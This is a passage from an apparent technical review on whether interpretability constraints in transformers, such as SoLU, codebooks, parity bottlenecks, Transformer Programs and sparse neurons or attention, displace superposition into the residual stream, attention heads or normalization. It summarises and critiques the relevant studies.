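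LayerNorm probably does amplify this neuron's faint response to unrelated text. On a token where no neuron is strongly active, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges every activation. The sorting can't show whether the network uses that response. Later weights might use it as part of a mixed feature, or largely cancel it as noise. Because performance recovered when the normalization was added, Elhage and colleagues suspect that many hidden features are essential to achieving a low loss, though they call this evidence circumstantial.

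### A simpler explanation for the recovery

Elhage and colleagues originally added the normalization because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make the network easier to train. They now believe that at least part of the improvement comes from superposition carried in small activations that the normalization restores, but better scaling and easier training could account for much or even all of it.

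SoLU shrinks clean features much more in a wide layer than in the four-neuron example. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which presents an automatic method for describing neurons, uses a six-layer SoLU network with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If one of those neurons has an input of 4 and the rest are at 0, its softmax fraction is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3,071), or 1.7%. Its output is then 0.07, compared with 3.79 in the four-neuron example, and it would need an input of about 8 to keep half its value. Training can help by pushing the inputs of idle neurons below zero, but clean features still suppress one another, because two neurons with equally strong inputs can each keep at most half their value.

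SoLU alone therefore shrinks single-neuron features too, by a factor that changes from token to token. The outgoing weights are fixed, so they can't correct for this factor, but LayerNorm removes it. Even a network without superposition could lose performance under SoLU and regain it with LayerNorm.

Normalization also helps networks train in general. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes its effect on training stability as well documented, but reports that fine-tuning can remove every LayerNorm from OpenAI's GPT-2 models with only a small increase in loss. Normalization therefore seems to matter mainly during training in those models. But none of their LayerNorms has a softmax in front of it, so the result may not carry over to SoLU.

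Elhage and colleagues report interpretability ratings for the control network, which used LayerNorm without SoLU, but not its loss. That loss could have helped to separate the explanations. If the control had also had a lower loss than the standard transformer, part of the recovery would be a general benefit of normalization.

### Tests in other language models

A more direct test is to ablate the small activations and measure the change in loss. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) did this with a one-layer SoLU language model in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They selected the 10% of activations with the lowest values before the normalization and ablated the corresponding values after it. If small activations had carried superposition through the normalization, ablating some of them should have had a surprisingly large effect on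 the loss. They found no such group of activations, either in the lowest 10% or when they repeated the test on all the activations.

"Softmax Linear Units" also examines tokens where ablation did a lot of damage although no single neuron stood out, to check whether LayerNorm had enlarged the activations there more than elsewhere. It reports no difference and, having "failed to find compelling evidence", leaves the question open.

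This is a weak negative result. Bagiński and colleagues did the work in a hackathon and warn that they didn't check it carefully. They searched for individual weak activations with large effects, which would miss a feature spread across hundreds of neurons that each contribute little. They also measured enlargement by comparing the mean activation before and after the normalization. LayerNorm sets the mean to zero by design, apart from the learned gains and offsets, so this ratio is almost useless for measuring how much individual activations grew.

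In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared small SoLU and GELU models by stitching them together. They ran text through the early layers of one model, passed the residual stream through a trained linear map, and fed the result into the later layers of the other. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer tested, feeding a SoLU stream into a GELU model gave a higher loss than feeding a GELU stream into a SoLU model.

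Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, SoLU networks drop some features and the normalization restores only part of what SoLU suppresses, although the difference doesn't show up in performance on ordinary benchmarks. But their baseline runs suggest another possible explanation, because stitching a SoLU model to an identical copy of itself worked better than stitching a GELU model to its own copy. Perhaps stitched input, whatever its source, disrupts the later layers of SoLU models less. That alone would produce both results, even if the two kinds of stream carried equally useful information.

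No independent team seems to have repeated the blinded ratings or the comparison of weak activations before and after normalization. Open SoLU models have been available since 2022, but researchers have mostly relied on the original result. *Neuron to Graph*, for example, cites the higher share of single-feature neurons as a reason for choosing a SoLU model but doesn't measure it again.

### Toy networks and vision models

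Outside language models, SoLU has sometimes come with more overlap, not less. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, repeated the compression experiment from *Toy Models of Superposition* with six different activation functions. With ReLU and ten features in five dimensions, superposition was largely confined to rare features, but with SoLU every feature was in superposition at every level of sparsity.

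They report that in a larger version, with 200 features and 20 dimensions, SoLU packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when features were rare. That figure can't be a literal count, because 200 features in 20 dimensions is only ten per dimension. If their measure adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions, as the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* does, longer directions inflate it. SoLU probably encourages longer directions, since the softmax would otherwise make the outputs too small.

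The experiment also applied SoLU to the network's output, which already has one slot per feature, instead of to the hidden neurons, where it acts in a transformer. The superposition arose in the compressed layer before the output. Lad and Kostolansky note that a winner-takes-all function is badly suited to restoring several independent values, and suggest that the network mixes features to get information past it. That resembles displacement, because a function that favours one value at the output coincided with more overlap in a layer it didn't act on. But they compare patterns of overlap and not losses, so it isn't clear whether the SoLU networks kept their performance.

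Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to small image classifiers. They placed the pair at the end of each block, just before its output joins the residual stream. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the type of block:

- In MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two networks designed for phones, accuracy fell by nearly 50%.
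- In ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows ideas from vision transformers, it fell by about 1%.
- In MobileNeXt, it fell by 42% with batch normalization, which rescales each channel across many images, but by only 4% with layer normalization.

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the badly affected networks rely on interference and that SoLU removes it. This is hard to accept as it stands, because they put a LayerNorm directly after the SoLU. The LayerNorm cancels the softmax denominator, leaving LN(x · exp(x)), and so removes the special penalty on spread-out patterns. The loss of accuracy could come from the exponential, which still lets the strongest channel dominate the others, or from the normalization, which makes each block add a vector of roughly fixed length to the stream even when that vector isn't useful.

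They also measured how similar the channels' activation maps were. Under SoLU, the maps became more alike in MobileNetV3, the opposite of what SoLU's designers intended, and stayed about the same in ConvNeXt. However, this measure doesn't establish that more features overlapped, because two channels that fire on the same parts of an image count as similar even if each has a single clear meaning. Even if more features did overlap, MobileNetV3 couldn't count as a case of displacement, because it lost nearly half its accuracy.

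### SoLU and the three conditions for displacement

Later papers often describe the SoLU result more confidently than Elhage and colleagues did. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) says they "found" that SoLU pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and into the LayerNorm. They had only suspected something of the kind, and LayerNorm can't hold features because it just recentres and rescales the neurons' activations. Barez and colleagues more cautiously take the case as a sign that a local constraint may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and therefore as a reason to constrain the whole network.

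SoLU networks clearly meet the performance condition, one of the three conditions for displacement, since they matched standard transformers across almost four orders of magnitude in size. They only partly meet the condition about cleaner neurons. In models with up to 40 layers, more neurons had a recognisable meaning when they fired strongly, but the gain is uncertain at 64 layers. The ratings also describe activations that the rest of the network never receives in that form.

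The remaining condition requires a comparison with an unconstrained network, but the evidence from the "left" and "right" neuron compares two stages of the same network. Neurons in an ordinary GELU network also respond weakly to unrelated text, perhaps more than SoLU neurons do, and nobody seems to have sorted the GELU neurons' examples in the same way.

The evidence does support concealment, the weaker form of displacement, in which mixing becomes harder to see but does not necessarily increase. Algebraically, LayerNorm can restore a pattern that SoLU has made tiny. It is plausible but unproven that trained networks depend on this. Settling the question would require examining SoLU and GELU neurons across their full range of activation, both before and after normalization, and measuring how much each network's performance depends on the weak responses.

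## The residual stream: clean neurons that share a narrow channel

Three single-meaning neurons and a two-dimensional residual stream are enough to show how clean neurons can produce a mixed signal.

### Three clean neurons in a plane

Suppose each neuron fires at 1 when its own feature is present and at 0 otherwise. The neurons write to the stream along three directions, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

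w₂ = (−½, √3/2)

w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A unit in a later layer reads feature 1 by projecting the stream onto w₁:

| Features present | Stream | Reading of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

If the reading unit has a ReLU, it turns the −0.5 into the correct value, 0. The reading is then wrong only when feature 1 occurs together with another feature. Choosing a different reading direction doesn't solve this. The three writing directions add up to zero, so the separate readings of the three features also add up to zero for any reading direction. If feature 1 gives 1, the other two readings must add up to −1, and changing the direction only shifts the error from one to the other.

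Real streams have more dimensions than the example, but their neurons' directions still overlap. By the Welch bound, the squared overlap between n directions of length 1 in d dimensions averages at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)) over all pairs. For three directions in a plane, the bound is ¼, the square of the ½ overlap in the example. For 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional stream, it is about 0.003, so a typical (root-mean-square) overlap is at least 0.05. One overlap of that size does little harm, but the interference can add up when many neurons are active at once.

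The stream also has to carry the output of all the earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are 100 neurons before that point, and another 100 after it, for each dimension of the stream. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of something already in the stream. This can clear out information that is no longer needed, but features that later layers still need have to share the stream's dimensions.

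### Virtual weights and interference weights

No single matrix in a transformer connects a neuron in one layer directly to a neuron in a later one. The effective connection is a virtual weight, which comes from multiplying the matrix that writes to the stream by the matrix that reads from it:

V = W_in W_out

Here W_out belongs to the earlier layer and W_in to the later one. The entry Vᵢⱼ is the dot product of the direction that unit i reads and the direction that unit j writes. In the plane example, with three readers along the same three directions, the virtual weight is 1 between each neuron and the reader that shares its direction, and −½ between all other pairs.

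If each reader should respond only to its own neuron, the ideal matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which gives it rank 3. A product that passes through a two-dimensional stream has rank 2 at most, so no choice of weights can produce the ideal matrix. The −½ entries are interference weights, which are connections that exist because directions overlap and that either do nothing for the network's predictions or make them worse. In a language model, such a weight could link a neuron for French text to an unrelated neuron for base64. Anyone tracing the computation from the weights might look for a reason for that link.

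Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found these weights in the compression network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. That network reconstructs its features as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the entries of WᵀW are virtual weights between input features and output features. Because the task is to copy each feature, an uncompressed network would need only the diagonal entries. They gave the network 100 features, each present 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions.

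They offer two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have if the network didn't need to compress anything. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The definitions can disagree about a useful weight that compression has made too small. Removing that weight raises the loss, so the second definition doesn't count it as interference, but the first counts the shortfall in its value as interference.

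When Olah and colleagues trained the network twice from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In this network, size alone separates the two kinds fairly well. They then built a second network with a harder task. It squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions and had to reproduce a random pattern of connections between features instead of copying the features. In this second network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in real language models, so discarding the small weights would discard some useful ones.

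Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat these findings like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. They deliberately stopped training early because the result looked more like a real language model. When they trained the first network fully, its interference weights formed more regular patterns.

### Interference in a trained transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model had 256 stream dimensions, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization. Its neurons were not designed to be clean, so Turner et al. replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, an auxiliary network that resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. Multiplying out the connections between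 tokens, positions, features and outputs turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

They gave each virtual weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that connects a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, it is

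½ w² · E[s² p(1 − p)]

where E is the average over the training text. A large weight can therefore be ineffective, if the output token it promotes has almost no chance whenever the source is active.

For example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token, because other paths outweigh it.

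This weight connects an input token to an output token through the residual stream, and each end has a single meaning by definition. Interference still appeared with 4,096 tokens at each end and 256 dimensions between them. Because the path includes no neurons, making every MLP neuron monosemantic would not remove this interference.

Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found that interference was common but weak. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, though many of these were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 from a baseline of 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective helpful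 weights were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same type.

This is roughly what we would expect, since training puts strong pressure on connections that often spoil predictions and little on those that other paths outweigh. But tens of millions of helpful weights remained, many more than the original model had parameters, so removing the interference didn't make the model easy to interpret.

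The narrow stream may not have caused all the harmful weights. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have corrected some of them. Turner and colleagues argue that if the virtual weights were trained directly, there would be no reason for a weight like the one from "IN" to "utions" to be large. That seems right, but they didn't train a model with a wider stream to check how many harmful weights would disappear.

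### Would cleaner neurons increase the overlap?

Overlap in the stream counts as displacement only if it is greater than in a comparable network trained without the penalty. None of the studies described here trained such a pair of networks and compared the overlap in their streams, so the case for displacement into the stream rests only on a structural argument.

The structure doesn't determine whether the overlap would increase or decrease. An ordinary MLP layer writes some pattern to the stream for each feature, often using several mixed neurons. A cleaner layer could write exactly the same pattern from a single neuron, with that pattern as its outgoing weights, which would leave the stream unchanged.

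Adding neurons so that each feature has its own could increase overlap, because more columns would have to fit into the same stream. But going from 1,024 to 4,096 neurons in a 256-dimensional stream raises the minimum typical overlap only from about 0.054 to 0.061. A penalty on activity could reduce the damage from overlap, because it favours fewer active neurons at once, and interference does harm only when the neurons involved are active. Experiments would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

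Other designers have constrained what passes through the stream. Weight-sparse transformers limit how many stream dimensions each unit can read or write. Three other designs restrict what a layer adds to or reads from the stream, or how the stream is laid out.

### Codebooks: a short list of permitted outputs

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) adds a lookup step between each layer and the stream. The step compares the layer's output with a learned list of vectors, called codes, and replaces it with the sum of the k most similar codes. Each attention head has its own list, applied just before the head's result is projected into the stream, and each MLP layer has one for its final output. A code is either on or off, so it can't carry mixed features in small activations, as a softmax linear unit might.

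To test the method where they knew the features, they generated sequences from a random machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The sequences gave each state as two digits, and a four-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional stream had to predict the next digit. "Valid transitions" is the share of steps in the text it generated that the machine's rules allowed:

| Codebooks on | Active codes per codebook | Loss | Valid transitions |
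|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues allowed one active code per codebook and found codes that stood for individual states. When such a code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Swapping the codes in the MLP layers made the network predict as if the machine were in another state, so the codes did carry information about the state.

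However, this network got more than a third of its transitions wrong. Performance came close to the original only when many codes were active at once, and a combination of codes can then represent a feature that has no code of its own. Choosing 4 codes from 2,000 allows about 665 billion combinations. A pair of codes could mean something that neither means alone, and a list of what each code responds to would not show that meaning.

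Even when each codebook outputs only one code, the residual stream adds those codes together. The four-layer network has 16 attention heads and four MLP layers, so by the end the stream at each position is the sum of the original token's embedding and up to 20 codes. The codebooks contain thousands of codes, far more than can be mutually perpendicular in 128 dimensions. They restrict what each component adds to the stream, but they don't keep the codes separate once they are added.

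Features can also move to a neighbouring word. In a model trained on children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues found a code for fighting that might respond to "the" but not to "quarrel" beside it. They suspect the network stores information at nearby positions and retrieves it through attention.

How much codebooks raised the loss in language models depended heavily on the number of active codes. A 410-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.41 on Wikipedia text without codebooks, 2.74 with eight active codes per attention head, and 2.55 with 64. The loss with eight codes was close to the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

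### Parity bottlenecks: restricting what the MLP reads

A long list of codes at every layer takes a lot of memory. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoid this by computing the directions instead of learning them. Each direction has a number, and each of its coordinates is +1/√d or −1/√d, depending on whether a selected set of the number's binary digits contains an even or odd count of ones. (The exceptions are d extra directions that lie along the stream's own axes.)

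Before each MLP layer, the bottleneck approximates the stream vector with 48 of about 33,000 such directions, and the MLP receives only this approximation. The features are still in superposition, but Mack and colleagues prove that the overlap between any two directions is at most 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.045 for their larger model, which has a 2,048-dimensional stream.

This limit doesn't guarantee a clean reading. If all 48 directions are equally strong, the other 47 could shift one feature's reading by up to 2.1, more than the feature's own contribution of 1. With random signs, the error would typically be about 0.15.

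Matching the loss of an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter transformer took 6.7 times as many training tokens and 1.2 times as long per token, so training took about eight times as long. For the 200-million-parameter version, it took about 14 times as long. But in all three tasks they tried, Mack and colleagues could change the model's answers by editing fewer features than with a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model. The model's features scored lower than the autoencoders' on automatic tests of how well a written description fits each feature.

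Mack and colleagues write that there is "no hidden channel" into the MLP's computation, which is correct for any single MLP layer. But the bottleneck is on the branch that leads into the MLP, and the residual stream continues past it unchanged. Attention heads and the final step that predicts the next token still read the full stream. If the bottleneck at layer 5 leaves out a feature, an attention head can still copy that feature to another position, or a later bottleneck can pick it up.

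The positive and negative activations of a single direction usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues count them as two features. These pairs resemble the opposite pairs in the toy networks.

They also tried putting the bottleneck in front of attention. The loss was similar, but the features were harder to interpret, so they dropped the idea. Perhaps mixing moved into the codes once the network lost its unrestricted path, or perhaps these directions are poorly suited to attention. They give no figures that would distinguish these explanations. Their models would be a good place to look for displacement, because each has an ordinary counterpart with almost the same loss. They compare features, edits and steering, but not overlap in the unrestricted stream.

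### Transformer Programs: a separate slot for each variable

Interference disappears if no two units write to the same place. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, achieve this by replacing addition with concatenation. Each attention head or MLP layer appends its output to the stream as a new variable that no other unit can write to. A head reads exactly one variable for its query, one for its key and one for its value. After training, they convert the network into an equivalent Python program.

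A variable with k possible values takes up k numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. A program starts with one variable for the token and one for its position, and each head adds another, so a program with L layers of H heads needs a stream of (2 + LH)k numbers. A small demonstration with two layers, one head per layer and k = 10 needs 40 numbers. The one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied has four heads, 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 numbers. A Transformer Program of that size with one value per token would need 24,576 stream numbers for its attention layer alone.

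Performance also suffers on some tasks. The programs were over 99% accurate on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting eight symbols, but 76% accurate at listing symbols by frequency. They fell further behind standard transformers as inputs and vocabularies grew, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. But the best program beat a standard transformer at finding names in news articles, scoring 76.1 to 70.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

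Friedman and colleagues mostly blame training for the failures, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training didn't find. The network's final choices are all-or-nothing, but it has to learn by gradient descent, so it starts with soft choices. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes how a head can at first read a mixture of several variables. In the finished program, each head reads only one. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues this line of research with a "Discrete Transformer" from which programs can be extracted.

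Separate slots don't guarantee that each value has one meaning. In the program for finding names, four variables with 32 values each represented a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so each value covered more than 300 words on average. One value included "German", "television" and "newspaper", and another included "second", "told" and "spokesman". The four variables together allow about a million combinations, so the program can distinguish words that share a value in one of them.

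Because the slots are perpendicular, this is polysemanticity without superposition. Friedman and colleagues can trace exactly where each value goes, but to find out what a value means they have to look at all the words that share it, and it may have no single meaning.

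## Attention: features and operations spread across heads

Transformer Programs limit each head to one variable at a time, but most designs for single-meaning neurons don't constrain attention. Heads could therefore take over features, or even computations, that a constrained MLP layer now lacks the capacity for.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

If hⱼ is the residual stream at position j, a head adds this to the stream at position i:

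outᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV hⱼ

The matrix W_OV combines the head's value and output weights and determines what the head copies. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which determine how much it copies from each position, are a softmax over the scores hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ (leaving out a scaling factor), where W_QK combines the query and key weights.

An attention unit is an operation that attends from certain tokens to certain others and copies a particular property from them. The induction unit, for example, attends from the token "Harry" to the token that followed an earlier "Harry", in this case "Potter", and copies it. In attention superposition, a layer has more units than heads, so the units overlap, with a single unit spread over several heads and a single head contributing to several units.

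*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats the many heads that seem to do the same job on some inputs as evidence of attention superposition. But they could also be duplicates, if the network has more heads than it needs. The heads are in superposition only if they also do other jobs.

### Five units in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) provides the standard constructed example. It used five attention units, each with its own random copying matrix Wᵢ and, for every input, a random attention pattern Aᵢ. The matrices and patterns were mostly zeros. A model with only two heads had to reproduce the sum of what the five units copied, followed by a ReLU. The model received the five patterns and learned two mixing coefficients for each unit. It used these coefficients to blend the five patterns into two, and also to blend the five copying matrices.

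Write mᵢ for the pair of coefficients that belongs to unit i, which is an arrow in a plane. Multiplying out the two heads gives the following output before the ReLU, where X is the stream at all positions:

Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ·mⱼ) Aᵢ X Wⱼ

The terms with i = j are correct. In the others, the model looks where unit i looks but copies what unit j copies. These wrong terms would vanish if the five arrows were all perpendicular to each other, which is impossible in a plane. If the arrows were evenly spaced, neighbouring pairs would have an overlap of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81. The products mᵢ·mⱼ are the same kind of interference as in the toy compression networks, and Anthropic found that the trained coefficients formed a very similar geometry. With dense copying matrices, superposition mostly did not appear, probably because each wrong term then disturbs many outputs.

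This experiment falls short of a direct demonstration of attention superposition, although He, Wang and colleagues, who later tried to find attention units in language models, cite it as one. The experimenters supply all five attention patterns, so the model never computes one. The model can also blend the patterns with negative coefficients, while a real head's attention weights can't be negative. Anthropic researchers had built an earlier toy example, but they later decided that it wasn't quite attention superposition.

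*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) addresses part of this gap by studying softmax attention with learned patterns. The network was trained on several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, it used a separate pair for each task, but with only three heads for two tasks, all three contributed to both.

The queries and keys face a shortage of their own, since they too have to distinguish many relations between tokens in a limited number of dimensions. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing these relations among many small heads reduces the interference. (Weight-sparse transformers also use small heads.)

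### Attention units in language models

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for attention units in two trained models. Their method, Lorsa, trains a replacement for an attention layer to predict the original layer's output from the same input, roughly as a transcoder does for an MLP layer. The replacement has hundreds of times as many heads, but each head reads a single direction from the residual stream and writes a single direction back. Only the few most active heads contribute at each token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 of these heads replaced the 12 in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replaced the 32 in each layer, with 128 active per token.

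Many of the new heads had recognisable functions. One performed induction only for the word "you", and its output came about equally from two of the original induction heads. In Llama, He and colleagues found heads that retrieve one property of a number in a sum, such as whether it ends in 4, 5 or 6. Lorsa's automatic interpretability scores were about as good as those of sparse autoencoders. They were better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3, and not clearly different in the other 15.

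They then asked how many of Pythia's original heads it takes to account for 90% of each new head's output:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, which doesn't match this breakdown from its appendix. By either figure, a substantial minority of units aren't confined to a single head.

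Each original head serves many units partly because the method supplies about 500 times as many units as heads. The method doesn't build in the spread across heads to the same extent, but Lorsa could exaggerate it. In Pythia, groups of 64 Lorsa heads share their query and key weights, so a unit that needs its own attention pattern may have to use a blended one instead. He et al. also report that most Lorsa heads are inactive, and the table apparently includes the inactive ones.

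Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested more directly whether features are spread across heads. They trained a counterpart to a transcoder for attention in an 18-layer transformer. It had 100,000 features, each of which could move between positions using any weighted combination of the layer's own attention patterns. They also trained a version that restricted each feature to one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

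Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because a feature that can combine heads can always use just one. But a factor of two to four is large, and the odd connections would be expected if a single head's pattern mixes several units. The experimenters call these preliminary results moderate evidence for attention superposition, which seems about right.

Smaller studies support these findings. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature for questions that begin with "Which", to which three heads in the same layer each contributed more than 10% of the variance. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), sharpening only one head's attention often made the network perform worse. If the heads were just backups for one another, they probably would not depend on each other's exact weights in this way.

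Units may even be spread across layers. In *Progress on Attention*, a single sparse autoencoder for the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. But both layers read from the same residual stream, so they may simply be copying some of the same information.

None of these models had constraints on its neurons, so finding attention superposition in a network with single-meaning neurons would not by itself be evidence of displacement.

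### How a head could do a neuron's work

Huben and Morris (2023) prove in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that an attention head can, in theory, compute exactly what a neuron computes when the neuron's activation function is SiLU, x · sigmoid(x). A rescaled SiLU stays within about 0.02 of GELU.

Let x be the neuron's input. Allow the head to look at only two places, the current token and a fixed extra token from which it copies nothing. Give the current token a score of 0 and the extra token a score of −x. The softmax then assigns the current token a weight of

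1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) = sigmoid(x)

The head copies the value x from the current token, so its output is x · sigmoid(x), and the softmax acts as a soft threshold. At x = 4, the head puts 98% of its attention on the current token and outputs 3.93. At x = −4, it puts 98% on the extra token and outputs −0.07.

Real models have something like the extra token, because many heads attend heavily to the first token of the text. Attending to that token switches off a head that copies almost nothing from it. But the construction needs one head per neuron, and in *Sparse Transformer*, a 2026 study of clean neurons, each layer of the main model has 8,192 neurons and only eight heads. Each head computes one set of attention weights per token and applies it to everything it copies, so eight heads can't reproduce thousands of separate thresholds. Huben and Morris also restrict which tokens each head can attend to,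 and warn that building this restriction into the weights makes a network train poorly.

Training is more likely to use heads to combine information from different positions, which they already do well. Suppose a neuron fires when "bank" means the edge of a river, using information about "river" that a head has brought to that token. Under a penalty, the head could write the riverside meaning directly and leave the neuron inactive. The query-key score is high only when "bank" and "river" both occur, so it can serve as a logical AND. If the head did this for a hundred other word pairs, their meanings would have to share its value dimensions.

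There is some evidence that heads in ordinary models also do work that doesn't move information between positions. When Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained their features to predict the attention layer's output alone, some of the features attended only to the current token. A penalty on neurons therefore wouldn't have to create this ability, but the result doesn't show that training with the penalty would use it more.

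### Sparse neurons with unconstrained heads

No published experiment seems to have compared superposition in attention heads between networks with and without constrained MLP neurons. The closest is by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained five-layer models on simple children's stories and let only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire at any token. They did not constrain the heads. For comparison, they trained dense models with the same random seed and data order.

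A language model scored the neurons by describing what made each one fire, then using the description to predict whether it would fire on new text. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. A dense model with the same loss and an eighth as many neurons scored 0.605, and a dense model of the same width scored 0.667. So the sparse model's neurons were much cleaner without a higher loss, which satisfies two of the three conditions for displacement about as well as any study has. Testing the remaining condition requires a comparison of the heads, which Korznikov and colleagues don't report.

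Their analysis of circuits leaves the same gap. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability of "eat" when the researchers set the other neurons to zero but left every attention head running. Information about "hungry" can reach the last word only through the heads, so the heads could do much of the computation even if few neurons are needed. The researchers released all 35 models they trained, including the dense ones, so the missing comparison is feasible.

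Anthropic found a sparse neuron that relied on another part of the network. In a one-layer model trained with a penalty on its activations, one neuron responded to "'s" after "it", to a slash after "and", and to "of" after "many" or "some". No other neuron fired to distinguish the three cases, but the model still made sensible predictions for each because its output also drew on the residual stream. Anthropic calls this superposition between the neuron and the residual stream, and considers it worse than ordinary superposition within the MLP layer because the stream's axes have no special meaning.

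The three cases end in different tokens, and the stream already contains the current token's embedding, so the heads may not have been involved. There is also no matching model without the penalty to compare against, and such a model might have relied on the stream in the same way. When the experimenters removed the stream's direct path to the output, performance dropped severely and neurons mixed meanings in another way. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", and the model predicted suitable next tokens at each strength.

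### Making attention sparse instead

A constraint on attention could push mixing in the opposite direction, from heads into neurons. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took trained models and added a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. Each gate is either open or shut, and a shut gate blocks its connection completely, whereas an ordinary softmax gives every connection some weight. They then trained the models further to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss near a target.

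GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, with a loss of about 3.50, up from 3.48. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, with a loss of about 2.29, up from 2.25. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter, the number of heads that accounted for 90% of the behaviour fell from 61 to 9. Across several tasks, the number of heads needed fell by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5, and the number of individual connections by a factor of 5 to 97.

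Each task now depends on fewer heads, which looks like less spreading, but the surviving connections may carry more features than before. The penalty counts only open connections, not the features that pass through them.

Draye and colleagues take the result to mean that much of the original attention was redundant. The MLP layers might also have taken over some of its computation, since the extra training could change all of GPT-2's weights. Barez and colleagues give the need for fine-tuning, not displacement, as the main limitation of sparse attention, but the measurement that could rule out displacement is missing. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2's MLP layers with and without sparse attention, but used them to trace connections between features, not to check whether the neurons had become more mixed.

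## Concept bottlenecks and side networks: extra information in units assigned one meaning

Designers can also decide what each unit should mean before training starts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network g reads an X-ray x and scores concepts such as "bone spurs", and a second network f converts the scores into a grade for arthritis severity, f(g(x)). A doctor who sees that the score for bone spurs is wrong can correct it, and f recomputes the grade.

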